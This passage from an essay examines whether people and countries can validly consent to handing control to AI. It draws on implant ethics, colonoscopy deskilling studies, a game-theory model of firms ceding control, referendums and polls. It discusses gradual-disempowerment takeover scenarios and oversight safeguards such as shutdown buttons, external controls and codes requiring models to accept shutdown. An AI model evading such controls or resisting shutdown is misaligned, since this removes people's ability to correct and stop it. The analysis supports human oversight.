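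It is also hard to tell what caused a change. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* stresses that both Parkinson's disease and the drugs for it can alter mood, personality and thinking. A man who becomes apathetic a year after surgery might have become apathetic without it. Randomized trials could help separate these causes, but Wilt, Merner and colleagues listed the lack of them as a general weakness of the research in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (2021).

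Some studies do find unwelcome changes. In *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, which followed 40 patients for three months, relatives reported that the patients thought ahead less, but the patients didn't report this themselves. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, patients and relatives both tended to report less conscientiousness and more negative emotion, but only 17 of the 32 patients had DBS, and the rest used a drug pump.

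These results are compatible with Merner's, because a person can keep the qualities she values and still plan less carefully. The evidence so far suggests that DBS leaves most patients recognizably themselves, while a minority change in ways that they or their families dislike.

The exact percentage matters less for consent than one might think from the dispute, because under *Montgomery* doctors may have to mention even an uncommon risk. If 4 patients in 49 lose some of a quality they treasure, most people would want to know. But exaggerated warnings can also do harm by frightening people away from a treatment that would let them walk.

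### Losing the implant

An implant can change someone even if it only gives advice. In the first human trial of a device that forecast epileptic seizures, the implant read patients' brain activity and showed them how likely a seizure was, and they decided what to do. *Embodiment and Estrangement* quotes one woman from the trial who at first found the device alien and later said "it was me, it became me". She slept better, grew more confident, and could make decisions without worrying about what might happen. Another patient had the opposite experience.

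In 2023, Gilbert, Ienca and Cook described a woman with epilepsy who had to have an implant of this kind removed because the company that made it had failed, although she wanted to keep it. Some patients have wept at such removals, and *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms* quotes the words "I lost myself" from one report.

The right to withdraw from research was no use to her, because it lets a participant leave and she wanted to stay. The ordinary rules of consent don't oblige a company to keep going because a patient has come to depend on it. People who join trials generally know that trials end, but she accepted that risk before the device had changed her life, when she could no more imagine losing it than Paul's saxophonist could imagine seeing. She therefore didn't fully understand what the end of the arrangement would be like, just as she hadn't understood the beginning.

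Companies shouldn't all have to promise to support every implant forever, because few would then develop any. But a company could set aside money for maintenance, or agree in advance that another firm may take over the device. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* asks whether manufacturers should keep property rights over a device that has become part of someone's body. Even if the woman had owned her implant outright, she would have needed someone to maintain it.

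Patients can also be dependent in more ordinary ways. One of the Dutch OCD patients wanted to emigrate to be near his son but felt he couldn't, because he needed the hospital to adjust his stimulator and replace its batteries.

### What patients hear beforehand

British guidance tells doctors to explain a treatment's benefits, risks and uncertainties. Meier and D'Sa think this could require doctors to warn patients that deep brain stimulation may influence their later decisions. Doctors would give the warning before the implant operation and repeat it whenever the patient has to consent to another procedure. Meier and D'Sa say current practice largely ignores the possibility that a competent patient might choose differently with the device off.

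Patients don't always take in the risk of personality change. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* summarizes an Australian study that interviewed 11 patients and their caregivers before and after surgery, and found that they seemed to have limited awareness of this risk. *Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Its Earlier Use for Parkinson's Disease* reports American interviews in which about a tenth of patients had feared such changes before surgery. A longer talk with the doctor usually settled the fear, which is good only if the doctor was right to reassure them.

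*Nothing to Lose, Absolutely Everything to Gain*, a study of DBS for treatment-resistant depression, says that patients often feel hopeless when they decide, which can interfere with informed consent. Villiger argues that such misery gives someone good reason to gamble, but it may also keep her from taking in the odds.

Newer "adaptive" stimulators adjust the current automatically in response to brain signals, and American regulators approved one for Parkinson's disease in 2025. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 74 per cent of the researchers interviewed named patients' understanding and consent as one of the most pressing ethical concerns, and over half had encountered such problems in their own work. Some worried that patients with no other options feel pressure to take part, or forget that the treatment is experimental. Accepting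 an adaptive stimulator is closer to ceding control than accepting ordinary DBS, because nobody approves each adjustment. But doctors set the range of possible adjustments, so the patient, like Manson's biobank donor, is consenting to something with limits.

In November 2025, the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It isn't binding, but governments can base national policies on it (UN News, 2025). UNESCO (2025) lists free and informed decisions about one's own nervous system and mental health among its aims. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, people should be able to choose "at any time" whether to use neurotechnology. Read literally, that would have supported the woman with epilepsy in her choice to keep using her device,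 but it wouldn't have funded the device's upkeep.

### From implants to the handovers

The woman in the personal handover shares Adrian's difficulty, so she should ask people who knew her before, and who don't use the system, how she has changed. A country would struggle to find such people among its own citizens, since they would all live under the same system. It would have to ask foreigners, who might want the country weak for their own reasons.

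Like the epilepsy patient, she also depends on a supplier. If the company went bankrupt after ten years, she might lose both the system and the confidence she had built on it. A sensible contract would name who would run her affairs next and give her time to learn to run them herself. For a country, the danger is greater if the supplier is foreign, because another government might be able to order it to stop providing the service.

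Hospitals protect implant patients in ways that an AI company may not. The team that Merner and colleagues studied gave every candidate neurological and psychological tests before surgery, and the Amsterdam hospital offered DBS only to OCD patients for whom other treatments had failed. A company that charges by the month has little reason to turn anyone away. Unlike the first customers of a new AI system, Parkinson's patients can also learn from thousands of earlier patients.

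DBS also differs from medication in who can stop it. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) point out in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* that someone who dislikes a pill can stop taking it, but a DBS patient depends largely on the doctor to change the settings. This gives the patient less control, but the doctor has a professional duty to put the patient's interests first and can judge the effects from outside. If the woman wanted similar protection, then before the system began making her decisions she would have to give someone independent of the company the power to suspend it.

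## Whether control can be refused or taken back in practice

Someone with the power to suspend the system can protect the woman in the personal handover only if they would still dare to use that power and she could cope afterwards. The same applies to a country with a legal right to end its handover. People can also lose the practical ability to refuse without ever agreeing to a handover.

### Handover without a decision

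People can consent to each step of handing control to AI without consenting to the combined result, because they consent to a choice only as they understand it. Suppose a finance ministry lets an AI system forecast tax receipts. This seems safe because officials in the spending departments know roughly how much money is coming in and would notice a silly forecast. A year later, those departments hand their own estimates over to AI, which also seems safe because the finance ministry checks them. Both changes were sensible when ministers approved them, but each relied on human checkers whom the other removed, and nobody approved a government in which AI systems check one another.

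Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose control through many such steps, without any AI system seizing power. They say governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because governments and markets need people's work. For over a century, about 60 per cent of American GDP has gone to workers. If AI systems did that work, most of that money would go elsewhere, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to respond to its citizens.

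Valid consent requires the power to refuse, and much of people's power to refuse comes from being needed. A strike works because the factory can't run without the strikers. If AI replaced their labor, people could lose that power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may not notice the loss, since they could grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrank.

*Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique, points out that such scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI alongside a gradual loss of human power. That combination isn't guaranteed. Millions of people who lost their jobs within a few years might well vote to halt AI progress while their votes still counted. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion against such a halt, which is plausible but hard to predict.

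In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) name accumulated delegation as one route to this outcome and set a strict test for when it becomes permanent. People must have lost meaningful influence over civilization's direction and permanently lost any realistic means of regaining it. Dependence alone doesn't meet the test, nor does failing to recover by a particular date.

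By that test, a country whose officials can no longer write a budget hasn't lost control permanently if it could train new officials. But suppose training them takes six years and the country can manage on its last budget for only one year. It would need the system it was trying to leave for the other five, so it could regain control only if the system kept working properly while people prepared to replace it. A citizen who is 80 when the training starts may die before humans regain control, even if the country eventually succeeds.

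### Doctors without their assistant

The best evidence on whether people lose skills to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some AI systems highlight possible growths on the screen. In a 2025 paper in a Lancet journal, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared colonoscopies the doctors did *without* AI in the three months before its introduction with those they did *without* it in the three months after.

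Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. If the patients were otherwise alike, then in about 1 patient in 17 the doctors were missing adenomas they would previously have caught. The true fall in the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

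The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, so something else may have changed between the two. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, mentions seasonal variation and patient differences as possible explanations. However, the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, and according to *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging*, the later colonoscopies had features that would normally lead doctors to find more.

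A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It recorded how often each doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Colonoscopies with a growth of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
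|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after losing the AI than before getting it.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are compatible with anything between a fall to about 23 per cent and a rise to about 31 per cent, so they don't rule out a moderate loss. The trial counted only larger growths, so it could also have missed a decline in spotting tiny ones. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase, too few to say much about them individually. The Norwegian doctors had also joined a trial that ended with a phase without AI, so they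 may have taken more care to stay in practice.

The studies suggest that a few months of using AI may weaken an expert's visual judgment, but they don't establish it. They can't show what happens after ten years, and they concern doctors who learned the skill before AI arrived. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey of lung specialists, defines deskilling as the loss of abilities that clinicians already had. A country that wants to take back control may have a worse problem with people who never learned the skills it needs. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in a skill once they think AI will replace it, possibly years before it does. A retired budget official could perhaps relearn her job in a few months, but a 30-year-old who had never done it would need a teacher, and by then there might be none.

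Users may also have no chance to notice the loss. Randomized trials have repeatedly found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI than without it, according to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*. A hospital therefore has good reason to leave the AI on, and any decline in its doctors' unaided skill would show only when the AI was off. The woman in the handover could likewise get excellent results every year while becoming less able to leave. The company should warn her about this before she signs.

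### What a share of the work reveals

Some software engineers have delegated far more than these doctors. In the filing for its stock market listing, published in October 2026, Anthropic said that Claude now writes about 90 per cent of its own code, according to Ducellier's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026).

This figure measures how much of the work people have handed over, not how much control. An engineer who reads a proposed change and can reject it still has the final say, but she has less control if she approves changes she hasn't understood. Some of Claude's ordinary users do something similar when they send its messages to their partners unaltered. To judge whether a company could take the work back, we would need to know how long it could maintain its software with the model switched off. For a company that wrote 90 per cent of its code with AI, that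 might range from a week to a year, depending on how well its engineers knew the code.

### When refusing costs too much

Kulveit and colleagues predict that firms which insist on close human oversight will lose out to firms that don't, because AI systems will make better and faster decisions about investment and supplies. Suppose two rival firms each earn 10 while people make the final decisions in both. If only one cedes control to AI, it undercuts the other and earns 14, while its rival earns 2. If both cede, neither has an advantage and each earns 10 again. Suppose also that each firm's owners would pay 3 to keep control in human hands. What a firm gets, after subtracting that 3 whenever it cedes, is then:

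| | Rival keeps control | Rival cedes control |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps control | 10 | 2 |
| Firm cedes control | 14 − 3 = 11 | 10 − 3 = 7 |

Each firm does better by ceding control, whatever its rival does. Both therefore cede and get 7 each, although they would have preferred that both keep control and get 10 each. Neither firm has misunderstood anything, so more information wouldn't help.

The result depends on how much the owners value control. If they would pay 6 for it, ceding is worth 8 while the rival keeps control and 4 once the rival has ceded. Each firm would then keep control as long as it trusted the other to do the same, and regular inspections might be enough to secure that trust. If they would pay only 3, they would need an enforced rule. The firms' employees and customers may value human control much more than the owners do, but the table doesn't include their preferences.

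Two hostile countries could face the same choice about their armies, with more at stake than profit. If one lets an AI system order a counterattack within seconds, the other may feel that it can't wait for a general to make that decision.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic as making a similar argument in its filing. The company planned to have AI improve AI, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if this failed. It would accept outside evaluators in its own offices, but wanted the other measures for slowing down to cover the whole industry. What it told investors matches the table fairly well, although a company has an obvious interest in describing its choices as forced, and companies list every danger they can think of in such filings.

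Consent can be valid even when refusing means ruin. A patient who will die without an operation has no acceptable alternative, but her consent still gives the surgeon permission. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that a choice between working and starving can be voluntary if everyone who narrowed the options acted within their rights. On that view, the firm cedes control voluntarily, because its rival was entitled to cede control first.

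Serena Olsaretti disagrees with Nozick. She imagines Wendy, who can't leave her city because of an electric fence but is happy there and has no wish to go. Olsaretti thinks Wendy stays voluntarily. She also imagines Daisy, who is free to leave her city but would die in the desert around it. Olsaretti thinks Daisy doesn't stay voluntarily, because she stays only for lack of an acceptable alternative. A woman who loves life under a system she can't escape resembles Wendy. A country that would collapse without its system resembles Daisy, even if its constitution lets it leave at any time.

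Olsaretti seems right about what makes a choice voluntary, but the surgical patient shows that consent can sometimes be valid without being voluntary in her sense. The source of the pressure matters more. International law treats a treaty as void if one country obtained it by unlawfully threatening force, but not if a poor country signed it because it badly needed the trade. If the company in the personal handover persuaded lenders to turn away anyone who managed their own money, it couldn't rely on her agreement. It probably could if she felt pressure to agree only because its customers did better than she did.

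When ministers tell voters that there is no alternative to handing control to AI, a yes vote is poor evidence that voters want this. The claim may also be false if the rival country would sign a treaty, an option with no equivalent for a patient deciding whether to have a tumour removed.

In ordinary life, refusing usually isn't ruinous, but it is harder than people expect. Kane (2026) observes in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* that someone can turn off location tracking in one app and find that another app needs it to send her a taxi. If she gives up her smartphone, she may lose touch with people she knows. Kane also describes people who do refuse, such as those who hold gatherings without phones or resist AI at work. California's rideshare drivers have begun to organize against self-driving cars and call for more regulation. Of these responses, the drivers' approach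 best fits the two-firm problem, because a firm that refuses alone gets 2, but a rule that binds both firms gets each of them 10.

### Stopping a system and managing without it

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft published in September 2026, would require the AI models Microsoft builds itself to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules. The draft should guide the company's models from 2027, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. The code protects people only to the extent that training makes the models follow it.

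In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), argues that companies should treat a capable model like a powerful employee who might make mistakes or fall under someone else's influence. His proposed safeguards don't depend on the model behaving well. An authorized person should always be able to pause the model or shut it down mid-task. The controls on what it can see and do should sit outside it, where it can't tamper with them, and every important action should leave a record that people can read. The advice is sensible even though Microsoft sells software to the companies he is advising.

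A stop button works well for one model on known machines. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that it may not end a process that involves several systems in different organizations, or undo what people have already done on a system's advice. The button also helps only if someone notices the problem in time.

Being able to switch an AI system off doesn't ensure that people can manage without it. Suppose an AI system runs the supplies for a country's hospitals and an official switches it off. If nobody knows which hospital needs insulin, the official will probably switch it back on within days.

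Nadella's advice never to depend on a single model for anything important would help with part of this, because another model could take over the deliveries. The country would no longer depend on one supplier, but people would still not be back in charge. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that a backup has to be independent of the fault. A second copy of the same system would keep delivering insulin, but it may have the same defect that made the official want to shut down the first.

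To take control back themselves, people need what Sienicki and Sienicki call retained human expertise and tested transition procedures. In 2013, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often on ordinary flights, after finding an increase in manual flying errors. A hospital could likewise schedule some colonoscopies without AI, although neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study tested whether that preserves skill.

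The woman could run her own finances for one month a year. A country could have officials write a complete budget every year without the system and compare it with the real one. It could also have human officers command part of each military exercise. These drills should sometimes come without warning. They should also last long enough that people can't get by on easy improvisations, since a weekend without the system would mostly test whether people could postpone decisions.

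Drills cost money, and people will do some things worse during them. In the two-firm example, a firm that spent 1 on drills every year would be at a disadvantage against a rival that didn't, so it would be tempted to cut them. Competing firms are therefore unlikely to keep up their drills unless a regulator requires all of them to. Countries would need a treaty for the same purpose, with inspectors who could watch the drills.

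## What referendums and polls show about informed and lasting mandates

Drills and treaties may help a country take back control from an AI system, but they don't settle whether its citizens validly gave that control away. No country has voted on such a handover, but voters have decided other large questions whose results they couldn't foresee. Several of those votes are now old enough to show how long a mandate lasts.

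| Vote | Question | Result | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 1980 | Which of three plans for nuclear power to follow | 18.9%, 39.1% and 38.7% | 76% |
| Quebec, 1995 | Whether to become sovereign after offering Canada a partnership | 50.6% no | 94% |
| United Kingdom, 2016 | Whether to remain in the European Union or leave | 51.9% leave | 72% |
| Ireland, 2018 | Whether to replace the constitutional ban on abortion with a power to legislate | 66.4% yes | 64% |
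| Chile, 2022 | Whether to adopt a draft constitution | 61.9% no | 86% |
| Chile, 2023 | Whether to adopt a second draft | 55.8% no | 84% |

### What the Brexit vote authorized

According to Real Instituto Elcano's *Ten years on from the Brexit referendum* (2026), Prime Minister David Cameron was confident that Remain would win when he called the 2016 referendum, and his government made almost no plans for losing. The question on the ballot paper, according to ElectionGuide, was whether the country should "remain a member of the European Union or leave the European Union". About 17.4 million people voted to leave and 16.1 million to remain. The Electoral Commission's *National turnout for the EU Referendum is announced* (2016) puts the electorate at 46.5 million, so about 37 per cent of the electorate voted to leave.

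Voters in Britain's 2016 referendum knew what EU membership was like after 43 years of it, but they couldn't know what leaving would be like, partly because nobody had decided what form it would take. Britain could have stayed in the single market, like Norway, or settled for an ordinary trade deal, and Leave campaigners disagreed about which.

The High Court held that a referendum could only advise Parliament unless the law setting it up clearly said otherwise, according to a case summary from Maitland Chambers. The Supreme Court then ruled by 8 to 3 that ministers needed an Act of Parliament before giving notice to leave the EU, Fairclough (2017) reports in *New Judgment*. Parliament passed one, but the rulings did not settle which kind of exit voters had wanted. In early 2019 MPs rejected the government's withdrawal agreement three times, and none of the eight alternatives they voted on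 won a majority.

A majority can vote to leave even if no particular way of leaving has majority support. Suppose 52 of 100 voters choose to leave, but three of them would rather stay than lose access to the single market. A plan that gives up the single market then loses to staying by 51 to 49. If three others would rather stay than leave but keep the single market without a say in its rules, that plan loses too. Sixty per cent support for the national handover would be less fragile, but 11 such voters in every 100 would be enough to undo it.

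### Regret and the way back

*Ten years after the Brexit referendum* (Kellner, 2026) reports that 58 per cent of British voters think the country was wrong to leave the EU and 29 per cent think it was right. Some people have changed their minds. Kellner cites a study that followed Leave voters. In 2017, 57 per cent of them expected the economy to improve and immigration to fall, but by 2024 most felt those hopes had been dashed. The electorate has also changed, and voters under 25, who were too young to vote in 2016, oppose Brexit by ten to one. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *10 Years After the Brexit Referendum* (2026) says its polls have not found a majority for leaving since the referendum.

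This regret doesn't mean the vote authorized nothing. *The Brexit vote 10 years on* (2026), a King's College London survey of 2,245 adults, found that 43 per cent said Cameron was right to hold the referendum and 38 per cent said he was wrong. Apparently a fair number of people think the country made a mistake but don't object to the referendum itself. Most people treat a lost election the same way, and this attitude fits the idea that a mandate depends on how people decided rather than on how things turned out.

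The polls on rejoining the EU are more troubling for a handover of control to AI. When YouGov asked about rejoining in July 2025 without mentioning conditions, 54 per cent were in favour. When it added that Britain might have to join policies it had opted out of, support fell to 36 per cent. Britain is legally free to apply, but it can't simply resume the membership it gave up. A country that ended its arrangement with an AI system might likewise find that its former civil servants had retired and its allies had made other arrangements.

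### A clear majority on a clear question

In 1995 Quebec's government asked voters whether the province should become sovereign after making Canada a formal offer of partnership. The question referred to a bill and an agreement between party leaders. The proposal lost by about 54,000 votes out of 4.7 million. Polls at the time suggested that many Yes voters expected to keep their Canadian passports, and that some thought Quebec would still send members to the Canadian parliament. If 30,000 No voters had voted Yes, politicians would have had to work out what the Yes voters had approved.

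When the Canadian government asked the Supreme Court for its opinion, the judges answered in 1998 that Quebec couldn't leave on its own authority, but that a clear majority on a clear question would oblige the rest of Canada to negotiate. In the court's view, the vote wouldn't decide the outcome of those negotiations, which would have to settle matters such as the national debt, borders and the rights of minorities. The Cree and Inuit of northern Quebec had held their own votes in 1995, and about 95 per cent of those voting rejected separation.

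The judges declined to say what share of the vote would count as a clear majority, and left that to politicians. Parliament responded in 2000 with a law that has the House of Commons judge the question before the vote and the majority after it. Quebec passed its own law saying that half the votes plus one is enough. Judging the question beforehand seems fair, but judging the majority afterwards is much less fair, because a government that dislikes the result can always claim the majority wasn't clear enough. Anyone planning a vote on handing control to AI should fix the threshold before the campaign.

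### Voting on a finished text

Chileans voted separately on whether to replace their constitution and on what should replace it. In 2020, after months of mass protests, 78 per cent of those voting wanted a new constitution. An elected convention wrote one with 388 articles, the government handed out free copies, and in 2022 nearly 62 per cent voted against it. A second body, in which the right had the most seats, wrote another draft, but voters rejected that too, and the old constitution stayed in force.

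Chile's process worked rather well as a way of obtaining consent, although it was a failure for people who had hoped for a new constitution. Under British rules, the 2020 vote would have authorized whatever the convention produced. Chileans could read the text first, and they could reject it without losing much, because they would keep a constitution they had lived under for decades and could still amend. They couldn't know how judges would interpret the new articles, but nobody adopting a constitution can know that.

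Irish voters had even more information. A citizens' assembly of 99 members and a judge spent five weekends on the abortion ban between November 2016 and April 2017, hearing from doctors, lawyers and women affected by it. A parliamentary committee reviewed its recommendations, and the government published an outline of the law it would pass, which allowed abortion on request up to 12 weeks. Two thirds voted yes in May 2018, Parliament passed much the same law that December, and services began in January. Voters could also learn from Britain, which had allowed abortion for fifty years and where more than 3,000 women with Irish addresses went for one each year. So we can learn a lot from the Irish vote about how to prepare a decision, but less about whether a population can authorize something that no country has tried.

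A citizens' assembly doesn't guarantee that voters will agree either. In 2024, 68 per cent of Irish voters rejected an amendment on the family and 74 per cent rejected one on care. Both were based on the proposals of another citizens' assembly, although the government had replaced some of the assembly's wording.

### A deadline thirty years away

Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in March 1980, a year after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Voters chose among three plans. Two would have completed a programme of twelve reactors and then phased out nuclear power as the country's need for electricity allowed, and one of these also included public ownership. The third would have closed the six working reactors within ten years. No plan kept nuclear power permanently, so voters who wanted to keep it could only choose the slowest phase-out. Parliament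 read the result as support for closing every reactor by 2010.

In 1997, Sweden's parliament dropped the deadline for phasing out nuclear power. In 2010 it voted, by a margin of two votes, to let companies replace old reactors with new ones, and more recent governments have promised to build more. Sweden never held another referendum on nuclear power. Over the same period it closed six of its twelve reactors, some of them because they no longer made money.

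Whether this betrayed the voters depends on how long a referendum should bind a country. The voters couldn't have foreseen how much climate change would matter, and by 2010 no Swede under 48 had been old enough to vote in it. It would be strange if the result still bound those younger Swedes. But if Parliament may set aside a popular vote once enough has changed, citizens who approved an AI system on condition that it ended in 2055 couldn't rely on that condition. They could rely on it more if the system needed new approval to continue than if somebody had to act to stop it.

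### Whether deliberation makes voters better informed

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think if it had time to study and discuss an issue. Researchers survey a random sample, bring a few hundred of them together with balanced briefings and experts to question, and survey them again. Participants usually know more afterwards, often scoring about 10 to 20 percentage points higher on factual questions, and their opinions can shift by as much. Before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, 347 people met for a weekend in Canberra, and support for the proposal among them rose from 57 to 73 per cent. In the referendum two weeks later, 45 per cent of voters supported it.

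The people in the room had learned a good deal, but everyone else had stayed at home. If an assembly of 100 people gains 20 points of knowledge in a country with 50 million voters, the average voter gains

100 × 20 / 50,000,000 = 0.00004

points, unless the other voters hear about it. In Oregon they can. A panel of about two dozen citizens studies a ballot measure for several days and writes a page about it for the official voters' pamphlet. In experiments, people who read the page did better on factual questions than people who didn't. For a 2010 measure on mandatory prison sentences, reading it also cut support from about two thirds to about 40 per cent. The measure still passed with 57 per cent, presumably because many voters never read the page.

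Deliberation can inform voters roughly as a good doctor informs a patient, by making sure they have the available facts. But voters can't learn from it what it would be like to live for thirty years under budgets set by an AI system. It also gives a lot of influence to whoever writes the briefings, and the people best placed to write briefings on AI disagree with each other.

### What Americans say about superintelligence

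Polls suggest that most Americans don't want companies to build superintelligence, but the size of the majority depends heavily on the wording. In late September 2026 the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. Fifty-eight per cent opposed companies building it, and 61 per cent thought people would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

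The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. Asked to agree or disagree, 82 per cent agreed that companies shouldn't build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered adults four options instead. Only 30 per cent wanted to stop the development of powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47 per cent wanted to slow it down.

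Support was 82 per cent in the first of these polls and 30 per cent in the second, although the policies were similar. People tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement that a pollster reads out, and when the only alternative is to disagree, someone who wants to slow down can express that only by agreeing. The samples and the technology described also differ a little. A referendum usually has two options, like the first poll, so whoever drafts it could get a large majority for a policy that fewer than a third of people would pick from a longer list.

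*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly, and about eight in ten wanted the government to make human control a priority. Nobody could credibly claim that Americans have tacitly agreed to cede control to AI. But these answers don't amount to a mandate for a ban, because respondents hadn't heard its drawbacks. Support for a ban might fall, as support for rejoining the EU did, if the pollster mentioned slower progress on cancer or a foreign rival that carried on developing AI.

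### When the informed disagree

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own staff and the American public mostly the same questions about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 per cent of the staff who responded expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults. Over half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their present work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers.

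The samples were 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel, according to Park's Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The public could answer "don't know", and between 12 and 21 per cent did, depending on the question. The researchers excluded those answers; including them would have lowered the 39 per cent to between 31 and 34. When they repeated the survey in September, the figure had risen to 44 per cent.

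Voters can be informed without thinking as the staff do. The staff use the most advanced systems every day, so their view of what is coming deserves weight. But they also chose to work for an AI company and do well if it does well. And people who expect AI to become very capable can still disagree about how to vote. An engineer who thinks a Nobel-level system is three years away may be more frightened of giving it control of the army than a neighbour who thinks it will never come.

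Experts also disagree about whether AI will be good for the country, so an electorate that agreed with them would still be divided. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports that in a 2024 survey, 56 per cent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, 15 per cent expected a negative one, and most of the rest expected an equal mix. Among the public, 17 per cent expected a positive effect and 35 per cent a negative one.

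Medicine has a more useful standard, under which a patient whose two surgeons disagree can still give informed consent if she knows that they disagree and roughly why. By analogy, voters are informed even without knowing which experts are right, provided they know what the experts dispute, what each side would expect to see if it were right, and who stands to gain.

This standard helps most when the dispute is about facts. Suppose two citizens both think the national handover would be worth 10 if the system turned out to be as capable as its makers say, and −10 if it didn't. One puts the chance at 90 per cent and the other at 40. The handover is then worth

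0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8

to the first and

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2

to the second. They want exactly the same things and vote on opposite sides, and the count will reveal only which forecast is more popular. Sacher and colleagues found something like this about jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, so the two seem to differ about what AI will do more than about what would follow. Both citizens could support a handover that took effect only if the system first passed tests they had agreed on. They couldn't settle a disagreement about values that way, such as how much it matters to be governed by people.

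### Four safeguards

Requiring a supermajority is the simplest protection. A 60 per cent rule would have stopped Brexit and let the Irish amendment through. In 2005, 57.7 per cent of voters in British Columbia supported a new voting system proposed by a citizens' assembly, just short of the 60 per cent it needed. Four years later support had fallen to 39 per cent, which suggests that the earlier support was not firm. But a high threshold only tests how widely people agree, not how well they understand the choice. In Chile, 78 per cent supported having a new constitution, enough to meet almost any threshold, but two years later voters rejected the one they were offered.

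Some countries require a minimum share of the whole electorate instead. Scotland's 1979 vote for its own assembly failed under such a rule, because the 52 per cent who voted yes were only a third of the electorate. A rule requiring half the electorate would also have blocked the Irish amendment, which about 43 per cent of the electorate supported. Such a rule seems too strict for a law that Parliament can amend, but perhaps not for a handover of control that nobody could undo.

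A **second vote** deals better with what went wrong in Britain, because people can approve the idea first and the terms later. It has to be planned from the start. Irish voters rejected the EU's Lisbon Treaty in 2008 and approved it in 2009 after the government obtained some assurances, and critics complained that voters would not have been asked again if they had said yes the first time. In the King's College London survey, 48 per cent of Britons supported another EU referendum within five years and 27 per cent opposed one, but a vote on the exit terms in 2019 would have come before people had rearranged their businesses and lives. For the national handover, the second vote should likewise come while ministers still run the budget.

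An **expiry date** requires less foresight from voters than the other safeguards. They only have to judge the past five years under the system, not predict the next thirty. It also suits a subject on which public expectations moved by five points in a month. Its main weakness is that renewal can become a habit. The US Congress attached expiry dates to sixteen provisions of the Patriot Act, the surveillance law it passed after the attacks of September 2001. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent, and it renewed the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020. Citizens who have come to depend on a system, or whose views it has shaped, may renew it just as readily.

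**Staged approval** would let voters see the system at work before giving it more power. The country might approve a trial on one region's budget, then the national budget, and only much later defence, with a separate vote each time. The steps could still add up to a handover nobody chose, especially if each stage leaves fewer officials who can do the work. To prevent that, every ballot paper should state how the country would return to the previous stage, and auditors independent of the system should test that return before the vote.

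These protections work best together. A government might hold a first vote on the principle, run a trial, publish the terms, and then hold a second vote that needs 60 per cent to pass, with the authority lapsing after five years unless voters renew it. That would take most of a decade, and a government facing a rival with a faster army might say it couldn't wait that long. It could still include the expiry date, which wouldn't delay the start.
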